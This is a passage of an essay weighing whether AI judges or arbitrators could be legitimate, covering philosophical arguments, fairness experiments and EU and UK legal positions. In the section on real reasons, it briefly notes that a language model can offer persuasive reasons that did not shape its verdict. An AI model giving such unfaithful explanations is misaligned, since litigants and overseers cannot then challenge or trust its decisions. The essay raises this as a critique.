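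Another of Estlund's ideas might justify a judge's authority without relying on the law. In his example, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash, and he refuses to take orders. Estlund thinks the passenger is bound to obey anyway, because it is wrong of him not to accept her authority. Perhaps it is also wrong to reject a far more accurate judge while thousands of people wait for a hearing. But the passenger has no time to find someone else to lead, whereas a court can usually offer a human judge.

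### Arbitration that both sides chose

If a landlord and a tenant freely agree to let a machine settle their dispute, their agreement makes it boss for that dispute, which answers Estlund's question. On Raz's view, consent alone doesn't make a bad arbitrator legitimate, but two people who knowingly choose an accurate and inexpensive one are probably acting well on their own reasons.

Geoffrey Vos, as head of civil justice in England and Wales, made the same distinction between courts and arbitration. In *AI in Arbitration*, Vos (2026) says that parties who can choose their procedure and governing law can also choose a machine to decide, and that this doesn't unduly worry him. He points to eBay, whose users accept its decisions in some 60 million disputes a year, though he only presumes that software makes them. He worries more about what happens when a machine's award is wrong. A losing party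 in England could argue that the way the other side obtained the award was contrary to public policy, but nobody knows how courts would apply that test to a machine.

How freely the parties consented also matters. Two construction companies with lawyers can compare an AI arbitrator with a human one. A tenant has little choice if every flat in town comes with an AI arbitration clause in the lease. If the landlord also chose the provider, the tenant has the same reason to be suspicious as a litigant whom a court forces to use the system.

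### Someone who could stand in the litigant's place

Most defences of human judges rely on mistakes that machines make and people notice. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that defence to "wear thin" as machines improve. Their own argument, which applies even if the machine is better, is roughly this:

1. In a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be open to having such decisions made about them.
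2. A machine cannot be a defendant.
3. So a machine should not judge one.

They call the relationship in the first premise role-reversibility. A juror who can think "that could have been me" judges the defendant as an equal, and the verdict is part of how a community governs itself. The juror has to live under the same law as the defendant, but she doesn't need a stake in the case.

The argument rules out present machines and any future ones that can't stand trial. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Overloaded courts meet the condition as well as other courts do, because a judge can be sued or arrested no matter how many cases she has.

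But the condition is hard to apply consistently to human courts. A white judge in Charleston in 1800 could never have been a slave, so his court rightly fails the condition. A citizen who decides whether to deport a foreigner can't be deported either, yet few people think that only foreigners should decide such cases. One could say that the citizen might have been born abroad, but if it is enough that she might have been somebody else, the condition becomes easy to meet.

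In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a court with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if we want judges to live under the law so that they won't tolerate a cruel procedure, we could require the legislators and officials who adopt an AI judge to have it decide their own disputes. This reply works if role-reversibility is valuable for its effects, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks being judged by an equal is valuable in itself.

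In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A machine could reduce sentences, so their claim has to be that this wouldn't count as mercy. If their reason is that a machine could never need mercy itself, there are counterexamples. For example, Seneca, one of the philosophers they discuss, addressed his essay on mercy to the emperor Nero, even though no court was going to try Nero.

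### Someone who answers for the decision

If a human judge jails the wrong man, we know who made the decision. We can't punish a machine or make it ashamed, so critics say nobody is accountable for its verdicts.

Most ways of answering for a decision don't require a human judge. The state can pay compensation, another court can hear an appeal, and officials can withdraw the system and reopen its old cases. Human judges have limited personal accountability. In England and the United States, people generally can't sue them for a wrong verdict, and they rarely lose their jobs over one. A machine can't accept blame, so this argument requires that a named person or institution be responsible for the machine and have the power to correct it. The argument therefore rules out only machines that nobody supervises.

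One popular solution is to keep a human judge in charge. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes "simulated judgments", which a language model helps to write while the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. But the judge has that control only if she has time to read the file. If a system drafts 10,000 judgments a year and a judge spends five minutes on each, the checking takes about 830 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 5,000 hours, or the working year of about three judges. A court that adopted the system because it was short of judges will be tempted to allow only five minutes, and the judge will then be responsible for decisions she hasn't really made.

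Appeals to a human judge may be a less time-consuming way to make someone responsible. If one in ten of the same court's 10,000 cases led to a two-hour appeal, the appeals would take 2,000 hours. But people appeal only if they suspect a mistake and can afford to, so the court would also need to check a random sample of the cases that nobody appeals.

### The real reasons

A court that takes a tenant's money owes her an explanation, and she can challenge the explanation only if it is the real one. A language model can give good reasons that did not influence its verdict, and recent models can solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

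This is a strong objection to using such a model alone, but it doesn't apply to every machine. A simple risk score adds up points for a few facts, so anyone can repeat the calculation. But full transparency can also help people manipulate the result. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes a hypothetical system that fines drivers of flashy cars more heavily because they tend to drive faster. A reckless driver who knew this could paint her red car black to avoid the higher fine.

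Human courts often don't give their real reasons. The judges in the war-crimes experiment, for example, never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have swayed many of them. Juries in England and the United States normally give no reasons. A judge with a few minutes for each case may write a standard paragraph that would fit many other cases.

It may be enough for the loser of a case that the judge's stated reasons justify the verdict and that the verdict would have been different without them, even if they aren't a complete history of the judge's thinking. Researchers can test the second condition on a machine by changing a fact and running the case again. Chen and colleagues quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that nobody can reliably test a human judge by giving her the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a black one. If these two conditions are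 enough, a future machine might satisfy the demand for real reasons better than people do.

### Whether guilt should weigh on the judge

Chakravarti supports her claim that a guilty verdict should weigh on whoever pronounces it with the legal scholar James Whitman's history of reasonable doubt. Medieval Christian jurors were afraid to judge and punish because they believed that was God's role. By the 1700s, courts had acknowledged this hesitation by adopting the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt". Chakravarti contrasts these jurors with the AI judge in the 2026 film *Mercy*, which will execute a policeman unless he can lower his "guilt score" from 97.5 to 92 per cent.

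The film's threshold is alarming, whatever the judge feels, because it would condemn many innocent people. If 1,000 defendants each had an accurate guilt score of 93 per cent, the court would execute all of them, though about 70 would be innocent. A machine with a much higher threshold would avoid most of those 70 deaths without feeling the gravity of its decisions. So if feeling the weight of guilt matters because it protects innocent people, a machine may be able to protect them in another way.

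Chakravarti also thinks that a jury's verdict matters in itself, because it shows that people are willing to bear responsibility for a punishment. That argument would rule out any machine that feels nothing, however accurate, but not a future machine with feelings. It also hardly applies to a dispute about two months' rent.

Whitman's history is less helpful to this version of the argument. He suggests that requiring twelve jurors to agree gave them "moral comfort" by letting them share the responsibility. The courts were trying to make the weight of judgment bearable, and presumably a judge could also find comfort in a machine that agreed with her. Besides, more than nine in ten criminal convictions in the United States follow a guilty plea, so no jury considers whether the defendant did it. If the weight of judgment is essential, most American convictions already lack much of it. Chakravarti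 could reply, perhaps rightly, that this is a reason to hold more trials.

### How fair people think machine judges are

Raz holds that a court needs people to accept its decisions. Experiments give some idea of whether people would accept a machine's. In September 2020, Chen and colleagues asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who loses a dispute over a camera, is refused bail, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the text described both as highly competent. Participants rated the human's procedure 0.47 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

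The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker reached the result. A hearing raised the fairness rating by about 0.3 points, and so did an understandable process. The researchers found no sign that the human advantage depended on what was at stake, although a study of this size could have detected only a large difference.

A second study, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case and found that people rated human judges 0.58 points fairer than machines. A hearing again added about 0.29 points, and an understandable decision about 0.30. These gains were about the same for humans and machines, so the gap remained when both judges offered a hearing and an understandable decision. But people rated a machine that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. That comparison is relevant to a tenant whose local court decides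 without a hearing and explains very little.

In the bail study, beliefs about thoroughness and accuracy explained 27 and 29 per cent of the gap. Being heard seemed to matter less, although The Nation (2026) says that robot judges are "just computing" and can't reproduce the feeling of having one's argument heard. Whether John seemed to have had a voice explained only about 2 per cent of the gap, and whether the decision-maker understood him explained 12 per cent. These figures depend on strong assumptions that Chen and colleagues couldn't test, and people reading a story may care less about being heard than a man facing jail would. Still, the figures suggest that the gap could shrink if people came to believe that machines were more accurate.

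Giving reasons also narrows the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans official letters refusing a nursery place, a university place or an asylum seeker's request to move. These were administrative decisions, not court cases. When the letters gave no reasons, people rated human decisions about 0.58 points fairer than automated ones on a seven-point scale. When the letters gave reasons specific to the case, the gap fell to about 0.2.

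Courts should be cautious about relying on such ratings. Letters saying only that officials had followed "the applicable regulations" gave the applicant no information, yet they raised the ratings by 0.39 points for human decisions and 0.30 for automated ones.

A human who approves the machine's decision seems to reassure people just as easily. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants in which a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. This removed the perceived fairness gap between human and AI judges, even when the human hardly checked the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people saw joint decisions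 much as they saw human ones.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a bad system look legitimate. Their finding supports Estlund's distinction between being acceptable and being accepted. A judge who signs drafts without reading them might get all the obedience Raz's theory requires, but the tenant would have a justified complaint if she found out.

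### What the law and senior judges say

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI in courts rather than banning it. Annex III classes systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if they are used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Recital 61, which guides interpretation but isn't itself binding, states that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity".

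These requirements are not yet in force. Legislators had planned to apply them from August 2026, but an amending regulation dated 8 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) changed the timetable. The new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Other European law already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal effects, but exceptions include explicit consent and national laws with suitable safeguards. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and lawyers disagree about whether a machine could be one.

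Some courts outside Europe have been stricter. In India, the Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 forbids judges in its district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments, and leaves the judge fully responsible for every order.

Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, argues that people have a fundamental right to have other people make the final decision in their case, unless they agreed otherwise in advance. His main reason is that a court is the last resort. If a government program sets a pension wrongly, the pensioner can go to a judge, but after the final appeal there is nowhere else to go. This reason would hold even if the machine were wiser than the human judge, but it applies only to the final decision and doesn't settle who should decide the earlier stages. Vos expects machines to decide routine cases, though he doubts that a machine could be a tribunal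 under Article 6.

Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, adds that people need time to accept a decision that a machine makes in seconds, and need other people to help them understand it. He wants a careful public debate, followed by new legislation, before courts replace human decisions with machine ones. Sinha (2026), in *UK judge says AI will decide cases*, reports that Vos repeated in Sydney in August that machines shouldn't decide cases alone without the parties' fully informed consent. Vos was due to retire on 31 October, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*, and his speeches don't bind his successor.

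Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks that AI should never replace judges. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his view that a judge needs empathy, and that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". These are reasons to doubt that a machine would judge better, so they have little force once we assume it does. Sumption also argues that people won't accept an unwelcome decision from a machine as readily as from a person. The experiments support him, but they found a modest difference, which a token human reviewer could remove.

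Vos's condition of informed consent seems more promising than a permanent ban, but long waits for human judges could undermine it. A tenant who can have a machine's decision today or a human's in eighteen months may choose the machine only because she can't wait that long. Vos himself expects consent to become automatic as people see how much faster and cheaper machines are. A legislature could protect the choice by limiting the wait for a human judge, or by letting either side ask for one after seeing the machine's decision. The second option would cost more, because the losing side would often ask.
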